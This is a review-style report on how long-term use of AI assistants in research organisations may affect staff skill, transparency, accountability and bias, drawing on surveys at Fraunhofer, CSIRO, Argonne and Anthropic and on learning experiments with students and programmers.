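# Long-term use of AI assistants in research organisations: effects on skill, transparency, accountability and bias

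## AI assistants in research organisations and the four feared effects

An AI assistant is a general tool that drafts, summarises, searches, writes code or analyses data on request. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Both run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Over the past few years, research organisations have given such assistants to their scientists and administrators. These organisations include universities, national and company laboratories, and public institutes such as Fraunhofer in Germany and CSIRO in Australia.

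A hypothetical institute buys AI assistant licences for all its staff. Within months, staff write project reports much faster, a doctoral student with no training in programming has working analysis scripts, and the finance office clears its correspondence by noon. When management asks, people say they like the tool. Three years later, the assistant is used in almost everything the institute produces, and nobody knows what staff could still do without it because nobody has measured it. They might be able to do everything they did before, and more.

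The four feared effects of long-term AI assistant use would develop slowly. Staff may lose skills, outsiders may no longer be able to find out how a result was produced, it may become unclear who is accountable for the result, and bias may grow with use. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Schmidt, Petzolt et al., 2026) calls these effects highly relevant for a research organisation, but its survey of Copilot users at Fraunhofer took place too early to show any of them.

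### Who uses the assistants, and for what

Scientists use AI assistants to find and digest literature, draft papers and grant applications, write code, analyse data and try out ideas. Administrators use them to draft letters and minutes, summarise long documents and search rules on contracts or data protection. The two groups' work overlaps, since scientists at a public institute also plan projects and keep budgets.

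Researchers' use of AI has spread quickly. In a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide, 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, according to *Charting a Course for AI in Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. Only 27% thought they had enough training. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google and academic partners, and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Those scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. The two surveys questioned different people, and "some form of AI" includes specialised scientific models as well as assistants, so together they give only a rough idea of the trend.

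In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists had access through a free programme for researchers run by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An automatic classifier sorted the messages by research activity, and the team looked only at the categories to protect privacy. They also surveyed 251 of the participants.

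Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing made up 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study. Some 68% of the scientists had sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In about 23% of those messages, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. In most, the scientist brought a question or an idea and wanted help with it. More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review.

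The rate of follow-up is the figure most relevant to skill. After about a third of requests, scientists went back and asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. Liao and colleagues read this as a sign that scientists stay involved, which holds for that third of requests. In the other two thirds, scientists may have found the answer good, checked it elsewhere by running the code or opening the cited paper, or accepted it without checking. The message logs don't show which. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other problem.

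OpenAI had an interest in the result. Shan works for the company, Liao is a paid contractor there, and Chatterji has posts at both OpenAI and Duke University. The participants were also hardly typical scientists. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes a lottery among eligible applicants for the programme's first 10,000 places, so the participants had asked for the tool or belonged to a group that had. These problems do little to weaken the breakdown by task but matter more for the speed estimates. Scientists judged that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, with the largest gain in writing research software and the smallest in research administration. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts such estimates because people judge their own productivity badly, and AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse.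 Even a perfect measure of speed would show only how fast these scientists work while they have ChatGPT.

Anthropic's data show a different mix of tasks from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. Data analysis was the most common task, taking up 33.7% of sessions in the Claude app and 48.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, while coming up with ideas and hypotheses took up 4.2% and 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's 68% for ideas is a share of people rather than sessions. The two results are compatible because most scientists may use AI for ideas occasionally, in few of their sessions. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's accompanying survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as the activity that matters most to research results.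 So far, scientists seem to delegate much of the execution of research but less of the choice of what to research.

### From chat to agents

Most people first used AI assistants through a chat window, where the user asks and the model answers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, defines agentic tools as those that let users delegate multi-step tasks to a system that can use other software, open files, run commands and create or change documents. Its data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent, and most of the researchers work for OpenAI. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

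Anthropic released Claude Science, an agent for scientists, in June 2026. It can analyse data, write code, generate images and suggest workflows for laboratory experiments, according to Mackenzie's *Early verdicts on Claude Science*. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

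The move to agents matters for the four effects because it reduces people's contact with the work. People usually read a paragraph from a chat assistant before pasting it in, but someone who delegates a day's analysis to an agent can use the result after reading little or none of the record of steps. Most research on AI and skill so far concerns chat assistants, so it may understate the effects of agents.

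### The four effects defined

AI assistants can affect skill in two ways, deskilling and never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A statistician who has let an assistant choose her models for three years may no longer notice when it chooses badly. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in training because the tool did the work that would have taught it. A doctoral student who could not program when he started may still be unable to if the assistant wrote all his scripts. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human ability, distinguishes the two, and detecting each requires different evidence. To detect deskilling, a researcher has to know how good the statistician used to be. The student never had the skill, so the only useful comparison is with students who learned without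 the tool.

One has to distinguish assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the AI assistant, from unassisted competence, which is how well the same person does it without. Riva and colleagues insist that a rise in assisted performance is no evidence of a rise in unassisted competence, and the two can move in opposite directions. An institute can see only assisted performance in its reports, papers and deadlines. To assess unassisted competence, it would need a withdrawal test, which measures what people can do without the tool after a period of use and compares the result with a baseline or a control group.

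Transparency means that others can find out what the AI did in a piece of work, with which tool and version, and how somebody checked it. Suppose a team lets an assistant sort 300 interview transcripts into themes and leaves this out of the methods section. If another team sorts the transcripts by hand and gets different themes, it cannot find out why. Such omissions are common. *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors in a 2026 Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use.

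Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a piece of work, correct it and bear the consequences. Participants at a 2025 workshop described in Issues in Science and Technology discussed a pilot that used AI to write the consent documents patients sign before joining a clinical trial. If such a document misstates a risk, the responsible party could be the investigator who used the text, the ethics committee that approved it or the hospital that bought the tool, and each can blame another.

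Emerging bias is a systematic tilt in judgements, texts or choice of topics that appears or grows through continued use of AI. Participants at the same workshop heard about bias in language models that researchers had used to remove identifying details from clinical records before publishing them. If a model recognises some kinds of name better than others, patients whose names it often misses get less privacy. In one batch of records this is an ordinary flaw, but it becomes an emerging bias when the hospital runs every new batch through the same model for ten years and other groups build their studies on the result. Bias can also affect what people choose to study. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 quotes, fears that scientists who take their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics.

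### Where the idea of deskilling came from

The worry about skill is much older than language models. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American writer and former metal craftsman, argued that modern management separates planning work from doing it. In his account, managers and engineers keep the planning, while workers who once understood a whole craft carry out simple steps that others designed. Sociologists called this the deskilling thesis and argued over it for years, partly because new technology also creates skilled jobs.

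In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry in a short paper, "Ironies of Automation". She wrote about operators in automated industrial plants, who mostly watch the controls and step in when something goes wrong. Their manual skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over in abnormal conditions, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also saw that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running the process by hand. Later operators would not have that experience, a problem now called never-skilling.

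Braverman described workers who lost the planning of their work and were left to carry it out. A scientist who uses an AI agent still plans the work but delegates its execution. That may be the better position for many tasks, but Bainbridge's paper gives a reason for doubt, since her operators could not supervise well what they no longer did. Issues in Science and Technology makes a similar argument about research, that scientists who hand over literature review, data collection and analysis risk missing the familiarity with the material that good hypotheses and sound interpretation depend on.

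### How the effects may feed one another

Suppose the doctoral student now leads a group, and an assistant has analysed the data for his latest paper. He cannot tell whether the analysis is sound, because he never learned to do one himself. When a reviewer asks why it left out eleven measurements, he passes the question to the assistant and sends back its answer, which he cannot judge either. When the result turns out to be wrong, he is formally accountable as an author, but he can neither explain the error nor correct it. If the analysis was also biased, he did not notice, and his next grant proposal builds on it.

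In this story, the loss of skill comes first and leads to the other effects, because a person who cannot check a result cannot explain it or properly answer for it. Poor transparency can then let the loss of skill continue. If nobody records what the assistant did, the group leader's superiors see only good papers and have no reason to ask about his skills. Riva and colleagues suspect that the abilities people need to supervise and correct AI systems may be among the first to erode, which would make this loop worse. Both their suggestion and the whole chain of effects are conjecture.

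The link between loss of skill and the other effects could break at several points. Practice with an assistant may leave skill intact, or improve it. The group leader's own weakness matters less if a colleague, a second laboratory or, in mathematics, a program that verifies formal proofs does the checking. The other effects may also arise without any loss of skill. An excellent statistician may not disclose her use of AI because she finds the journal's rules confusing or fears for her reputation. Excellent scientists who consult the same model can also drift towards the same topics.

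If the four effects form a chain that starts with loss of skill, people who work poorly without an assistant should also be the ones who miss errors and cannot account for their results, and an institute that protected skill would also prevent much of the other three effects. If the effects occur independently, better training will do little for disclosure or bias.

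## What the first surveys inside research organisations found

The first studies inside research organisations contain no data on which staff had lost skill or whether the same people missed more errors, so they cannot show whether the four effects form a chain. Most of them began as evaluations of a pilot. The organisation had bought licences or set up its own chatbot, and it wanted to know whether staff used the tool and found it worth having. Researchers carried out such studies at Fraunhofer, CSIRO and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Anthropic studied its own staff, and an international team surveyed software engineering researchers. Skill, transparency, accountability and bias came up in most of these studies, either because researchers asked about them or because staff raised them unprompted.

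### Rising ratings at Fraunhofer

Fraunhofer has about 70 institutes for applied research and around 32,000 employees. In May 2024 it gave 550 of them a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Institutes and central offices nominated the users so that the group roughly matched the workforce in age, gender, type of work and experience with AI. Schmidt and colleagues invited all of them to fill in repeated questionnaires and analysed two rounds. In November and December 2024, 106 people answered, 66 of them scientists and 40 administrators. In March and April 2025, 90 people answered, 51 of them scientists and 39 administrators.

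Respondents rated statements about Copilot from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Five statements, on topics including productivity, workload and speed, made up a score for perceived usefulness. Other statements covered ease of use, output quality, technical reliability, harm from wrong output, and Copilot's usefulness for nine kinds of task.

| Average rating (−3 to +3) | Scientists, late 2024 | Scientists, spring 2025 | Administrators, late 2024 | Administrators, spring 2025 |
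|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| Ease of use | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output quality | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Harm from wrong output | −2.32 | −2.47 | −2.41 | −2.29 |

Scientists rated Copilot clearly higher in spring. Their usefulness score rose from 0.42 to 1.09 and their ease-of-use score from 0.74 to 1.31. These gains are small to moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.42 and 0.45. No other change between the rounds was statistically significant, meaning large enough that chance alone would seldom produce it. Schmidt and colleagues describe a plateau among administrators, who started higher. The evidence for this is weak, because the administrators' usefulness score also rose, by a d of 0.38, and a gain of that size can easily miss significance with only about 40 administrators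 in each round.

Schmidt and colleagues attribute the scientists' gains to learning and routine, with people working out through practice which of their tasks Copilot handles well. In support, they note that ratings of the tool itself changed less than ratings of its benefits. However, the scientists' scores for ease of use rose as much as those for usefulness.

This interpretation is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Few people answered both surveys, so the study is a repeated cross-section that compares largely different groups of people. Scientists who had stopped using Copilot by spring may have ignored the second invitation. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times between November and April, so the spring respondents were rating a somewhat different tool. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two samples may explain part of the change, and they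 present their results as hypotheses for later work.

In both rounds, both groups firmly disagreed that wrong output from Copilot had done harm. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that staff trust themselves to keep the tool under control or have good routines for checking its output. They may be right, but people can report only the harm they notice, and someone who had lost the ability to spot errors would give the same answer.

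Ratings for learning were muted, especially among scientists, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that staff treat Copilot more as help with tasks than as a way to learn. These ratings are the survey's closest evidence on skill, but they don't show whether skills declined, because a person may learn nothing from Copilot without losing any skill.

Schmidt and colleagues say they could not demonstrate any of the four effects because of their approach and the early timing, and they ask for future surveys to cover all four. But the questionnaire blocks they describe contain nothing on these effects, so repeating the same questions later would not have revealed them either.

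### The cost of checking at CSIRO

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried out Copilot from January to June 2024 in a joint trial of more than 50 government agencies. It gave 300 licences to staff who had expressed interest, spread across jobs, levels of seniority and backgrounds. *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) compares what these users expected beforehand with what they reported afterwards. The first survey drew 244 responses. The second drew 177, and the results cover 171 of them.

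Before the trial, 86% of respondents expected Copilot to save them time and 78% expected it to make them more productive. Afterwards, 37% agreed and another 37% somewhat agreed that it had saved them time, while 21% agreed and 37% somewhat agreed that it had made them more productive. Users were happiest with its help on emails and documents, where 64% saw a positive effect. On opportunities for innovation and creativity, 60% were neutral. When asked how likely they were to recommend Copilot to colleagues, users gave an average score of 7.13 out of 10.

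The share of people raising ethical worries rose from about 10% (24 people) before the trial to 18% (31 people) afterwards, when another 29 were unsure. Some had found that Copilot could turn up documents whose authors probably did not know colleagues could open them. Others mentioned plagiarism, bias in the training data, transcripts that failed on some accents, and the chance that managers would use Copilot to justify cutting administrative jobs. So a survey can pick up some problems within six months, at least those that users run into themselves. The size of the increase is less certain, because fewer people answered the second time and Bano and colleagues compared group totals without tracking individuals.

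Both questionnaires contained a statement about learning new skills with Copilot. The published results omit the responses to it and to a question on whether Copilot's output was transparent.

*A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 of the 300 Copilot users at CSIRO in mid-2024. Each interview took about an hour and followed a list of 32 open questions. Only six of the 27 felt that Copilot had met their expectations. Many described what Bano and colleagues call a productivity paradox, in which Copilot saved time on a draft or a summary but users then spent much of that time checking and correcting the result. The problem was worst in specialised work, where errors are harder to spot. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had applied the phrase "productivity paradox" to computing in the 1990s, when heavy investment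 often failed to bring the expected gains.

This checking takes effort, but it is also good news for anyone concerned with the four effects, because a user who checks still exercises judgement. The paradox could disappear because Copilot improves until there is little left to correct, or because users grow tired of checking and stop. Either would raise the score for perceived usefulness in a survey like Fraunhofer's. The Fraunhofer data give no sign that the scientists there had begun to check less, but they don't rule it out.

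When the CSIRO interviewers also asked directly about skills, most participants said Copilot had made little or no difference to theirs. A few thought they had become more efficient or communicated better, and one valued its coaching on emails because English was not their first language. Most also denied that they had become more dependent on technology, often saying they already depended on it completely. The exceptions were mainly in coding. One person had caught themselves not taking notes in a meeting because Copilot would do it, then realised they should have written the point down.

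These answers are weak evidence in either direction, because the participants had used Copilot for about half a year at most. Many also found it disappointing for anything beyond meetings and emails, so they probably used it too little for other work to lose skills there.

Most participants had noticed no bias, and several pointed out that they had only asked Copilot to summarise or reword things. One kept getting papers from the same few journal publishers and found that Copilot favoured international sources over local ones. Another had asked about women's roles in AI ethics and received a stereotyped answer about women being more caring. Six months was too short to show whether such flaws gradually change what CSIRO's researchers read and cite. One participant feared that, over the long term, an assistant would learn its users' preferences and show them only what they wanted to hear.

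The question on transparency was about how well Copilot explained its suggestions. Participants liked the references it attached to meeting summaries and web searches, but several could not recall it explaining its edits to their text. Such explanations matter to the user, but whether a colleague could later find out what Copilot had done in a piece of work is a separate issue. Nearly all participants said that the person who uses the output is accountable for it, and some added that the organisation must provide proper controls. Holding the user accountable is simple and probably sensible, but it assumes that the user has the time and ability to check the output.

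Bano and colleagues warn that volunteers may hold stronger views than other staff, that participants may have wanted to please, and that 27 people in one organisation cannot represent research staff in general. To protect anonymity, IT staff did the interviews and passed on transcripts without names. The IT department was also running the Copilot trial, which may have softened some answers, although many participants were blunt.

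### Worries about other people's skills

Argonne National Laboratory employs several thousand people and, like Fraunhofer, combines science with a large administrative operation. In January 2024 it opened its own chatbot, Argo, to all staff. Argo ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that users' text stayed inside the laboratory. For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) combined eight months of Argo's usage logs with 66 usable survey responses and 22 half-hour interviews. Dearing works at Argonne.

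Fewer than a tenth of employees used Argo in any month, but the number of users rose by 174% between the second month and the last. These figures don't count use of ChatGPT or other outside services, and 82% of the survey respondents had tried ChatGPT. Although the respondents were early adopters, only 29% agreed that language models had become essential to their workflow.

The logs recorded who used Argo, when, and how much text went in and came out, but not the text itself. This protects sensitive research, but it also meant that neither Wagman and colleagues nor the laboratory could see what staff had asked Argo to do unless a user had chosen to save the conversation.

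In their written answers, 44% of respondents mentioned unreliable output and 21% mentioned overreliance, meaning that people trust the tool too much and check too little. The 21% includes only respondents who raised overreliance unprompted, and more might have agreed if asked about it directly. Respondents who felt they understood the technology were afraid that colleagues would rely on it too much, not that they would themselves. One had seen "very smart researchers" use a chatbot to verify facts.

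Interviewees also described work that the assistant had made feasible for them. A safety specialist with no formal programming training had used a language model to write an application for the morning checks on the group's instruments. The application worked within a couple of days, and the specialist said it would otherwise have taken a significant amount of time. The laboratory gained a useful tool, but the specialist may struggle to find faults in its code.

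Scientists at Argonne agreed that nobody should use AI to fake research, but disagreed about almost all lesser uses. One thought it excessive to add a disclaimer to a paper for light help with wording. Another, discussing accountability, said that people can take up an error with the scientist who published it, but not with a chatbot. Wagman and colleagues left bias in training data out of their discussion because the participants who raised it did not connect it to their own work.

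Software engineering researchers worried about newcomers, whereas Argonne's staff had worried about colleagues. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had published in six leading outlets of the field between 2023 and 2025. It received 457 responses from June to September 2025. Of these respondents, 339 had used generative AI for research, 44 had used it only for other purposes and 29 had not used it. Use fell with seniority, from 86% of early-career researchers to 66% of those at an advanced stage.

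Many of these researchers have limited trust in the AI tools they use. Among those who used AI for research, 77% trusted it for writing and dissemination, 41% for analysis and interpretation and 25% for study design. Only 12% considered the tools reliable for research in general. Of the 138 people who described a way to limit the risks, 65% named some form of human control over the output. One of them argued that people should give AI only tasks they can already do well, a condition that doctoral students will often not meet.

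When Trinkenreich and colleagues asked whether the field should regulate the use of AI in research, 101 of the 119 people who answered said yes. Some of them said regulation was needed because automated research leaves newcomers fewer chances to learn. One respondent wanted to keep AI out of systematic literature reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question by a fixed method. This person had spent about five years learning to do such reviews and conceded that the objection might be a personal bias.

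Other respondents welcomed the same change. One was glad not to need expertise in a programming language or a method before using it, and compared this to Google removing the need to memorise facts. Another thought early feedback from AI would help students improve a manuscript before a supervisor saw it, but warned that students should still do their own writing. Too few people answered the open questions to show how common either view is. Trinkenreich and colleagues present their results as a baseline, and say that studies over time are needed to show how practices and perceptions change.

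Anthropic (2025) collected the most detailed remarks on skill. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity.

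Some interviewees worried about losing their skills. One explained that an engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the whole system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Supervising Claude also requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it is Bainbridge's argument applied to programmers.

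Their colleagues were less worried. One admitted to losing skills but did not mind, because the skills could come back if needed. Another said they learned faster because they could try out ideas more quickly. Some occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice. One senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but acknowledged that the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

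It is not known how many of Anthropic's staff share the fear. The published study gives no percentage, and its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, could not have produced one. None of the survey's 24 items concerns loss of skill, transparency, accountability or bias. The closest is about how often people use Claude to learn things such as new programming languages. The first item is for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who answer under their own names may exaggerate Claude's benefits, and that those with strong feelings about Claude may have been keener to take part. Having to give their names is also unlikely to encourage staff to tell their employer that they are getting worse at their jobs.

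Session data, which do not rely on self-reports, were also collected. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per session to 21.2, and the number of times a person stepped in with a message fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the tasks became harder. Staff therefore had less contact with each piece of work, but Anthropic did not test whether their skill suffered. Engineers still reported a good deal of checking, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

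A senior engineer at Anthropic said they would worry more about their own skills if they were earlier in their career. People also repeatedly told the other teams that the person at risk was someone else, a less careful colleague or a beginner. They may be right, since those who learned a job by hand have something to judge the assistant's work against. It may also be easier to see dependence in other people than in oneself. In the software engineering survey, at least, the early-career researchers others worried about were also the most likely to use AI.

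### Opinions and measurements

Of these studies, only the CSIRO interviews included questions related to all four effects. No team measured any of the effects, for instance by testing staff after taking the AI away or by comparing what staff disclosed with what the AI had done. Every table entry other than "no question" or "no result" describes opinions.

| Study | Skill | Transparency | Accountability | Emerging bias |
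|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, Fraunhofer surveys | No question on skill loss; rating of Copilot's usefulness for learning | No question | No question | No question |
| Bano and colleagues, CSIRO surveys | Statement on learning new skills, no published result | Question on Copilot's output, no published result | No question | Some raised bias in training data |
| Bano and colleagues, CSIRO interviews | Opinions on own skills and dependence | Opinions on how well Copilot explains itself | Opinions on who should answer for errors | Opinions on bias in single answers; one fear about the long term |
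| Wagman and colleagues, Argonne | 21% raised overreliance | Opinions on disclosure in papers | Some raised it in interviews | Some raised bias in training data; left out of the discussion |
| Trinkenreich and colleagues, software engineering researchers | Some raised lost training for newcomers | Some proposed disclosure as a safeguard | Some stressed that humans remain responsible | Some raised bias as a risk |
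| Anthropic, survey of own staff | No question | No question | No question | No question |
| Anthropic, interviews with own staff | Opinions on own skills, without percentages | No result | One remark on answering for Claude's work | No result |

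## How handing over a task can weaken or build a skill

Some staff in these surveys feared that an assistant would cost them skills, and others thought they learned faster with one. Both can be right, because handing a task to an AI assistant takes away a chance to practise but may provide an explanation that no colleague had time to give. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have run short experiments in which people work with an assistant and then take a test without it. The participants were students, programmers and paid online volunteers, so the results apply to research staff only by analogy.

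### Practice, persistence and explanation

People learn much of a skill from the parts of a task that go wrong, as Anthropic's engineers do when they track down a bug by hand. If an assistant gets the task right the first time, they lose that chance to learn. Psychologists call shifting mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading", and it is often harmless. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. For example, software that formats a bibliography takes over a task that few scientists miss practising.

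Less practice may also lead to less persistence. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that an assistant that finishes tasks in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Working alone then feels harder, so people hand over the next task sooner, and their expectations shift again. If this is correct, people who lose persistence will also get less practice from the tasks they still do alone, because they give up on them earlier.

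A third step concerns people's judgement of their own ability. Liu and colleagues argue that people learn what they can do by struggling with problems on their own, and that an assistant takes away the struggle. Scientists who overrate their grasp of a method will check the assistant's work too lightly, and those who underrate it will ask for help they don't need.

Explanation and feedback counteract all three steps. An assistant can explain a concept when the question comes up, at the level the person asks for, and answer follow-up questions that a junior scientist might not dare ask a professor. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment on mathematics with 274 participants. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Hints written by human tutors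 did not produce larger gains than ChatGPT's.

### A simple model of skill over time

A simple formula illustrates how these effects could add up over months, but nobody has estimated its values for research staff.

next month's skill = (1 − d) × skill + d × (p + g × a)

Here p is the share of tasks a person does unaided and a is the share they do with the assistant, so p + a = 1. g is how much an assisted task teaches relative to an unaided one, and d is the fraction of skill that fades each month and that the month's work has to replace. A skill of 1 is the level of a professional who does everything unaided and stays in practice.

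Suppose d is 0.05 and a professional does 40% of her tasks unaided. If assisted tasks teach her nothing (g = 0), her skill falls from 1 to 0.97 after one month (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4), about 0.89 after 4 months and 0.58 after 24. If an assisted task teaches half as much as an unaided one (g = 0.5), her skill settles at 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The same formula also describes never-skilling, where the person starts at 0.

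| Person and value of g | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, g = 0 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Professional, g = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Learner without an assistant | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Learner, g = 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Learner, g = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The decay rate affects only how fast skill changes. With d at 0.01, the professional with g = 0 still has a skill of 0.87 after two years, but it is still falling toward the same 0.4. Her final skill depends on how much work she does alone and on what assisted work teaches her. If g is 1, using the assistant does not lower her skill, and if g is above 1, she ends up more skilled than she would have been without it. That could happen if the assistant explains things she would never have worked out herself.

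The model holds p fixed, but a person who loses persistence will do fewer tasks alone over time. If the professional's unaided share drops from 40% to 20%, her long-run skill at g = 0 drops to 0.2. The model also uses the share of tasks rather than their number, so it doesn't account for a scientist who now runs three times as many analyses but still does as many by hand as before. Finally, it treats skill as one quantity, although a programmer can forget a language's commands and still recognise good code.

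### Experiments that found a loss

Programmers usually learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code, by running into errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. A random half could consult a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, developers who had used the assistant scored about 50% on average and the others about 67% (d = 0.74). According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

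The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those developers learned to debug.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had used the assistant into six patterns of use. Four developers who had the assistant write everything scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, scored 24% and were also the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who generated code and then questioned the assistant until they understood it scored 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, and the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts.

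*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, which compared three ways of practising mathematics at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group had textbooks and notes, a second also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the solutions.

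An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, pupils with the chat version did 48% better than those with only books, and pupils with the hint version did 127% better. On the exam, which all pupils sat without AI, the chat group did 17% worse than the book group. Bastani and colleagues write that pupils had used the chat version as a "crutch". The hint version largely avoided this loss, but its pupils did little or no better on the exam than the book group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. Even with a well-designed tutor, assisted performance was a poor guide to unassisted competence.

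Writing about a text, like fixing code, can build understanding. In *Experimental Evidence on Negative Impact of Generative AI on Scientific Learning Outcomes* (2023), people read scientific material and wrote an assignment about it. Those who wrote unaided then scored 66.7% on comprehension, compared with 48.4% for those who let AI do the writing. AI has become far better since, but better AI doesn't help readers who skip the thinking that writing requires.

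Liu and colleagues tested persistence by letting people skip problems without penalty. In their first experiment, 354 adults in the United States worked through fraction problems online, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant had the solution to each problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems without AI. Former AI users solved 57% of these, against 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, against 11%.

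The design probably exaggerated that gap. The team excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first twelve problems, which removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. Someone who was very weak at fractions could stay in the AI group because the assistant supplied the answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested all 667 people in the second experiment before giving anyone the assistant. The AI group later solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could be chance. A third experiment, with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, found a larger gap, with 76% correct in the AI group and 89% in the control group, and here the AI group clearly skipped more. Across the three experiments, which recruited 1,222 people in all, the loss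 in unassisted performance is well established. The loss of persistence is less certain because the second experiment, the largest, did not clearly show it.

The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as the control group. But these groups probably differed from the start in ways that the three easy questions beforehand did not reveal, so asking for answers may not have caused the loss. People who had access to the assistant but said they had not used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, although both had worked alone. The assistant is unlikely to explain that difference. Similarly, the answer-seekers may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

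### Experiments that found a gain, or no loss

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect with an ordinary assistant. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, which about two thirds used. The other half had Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a short test without AI. A week later, they took a longer, unannounced test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without AI.

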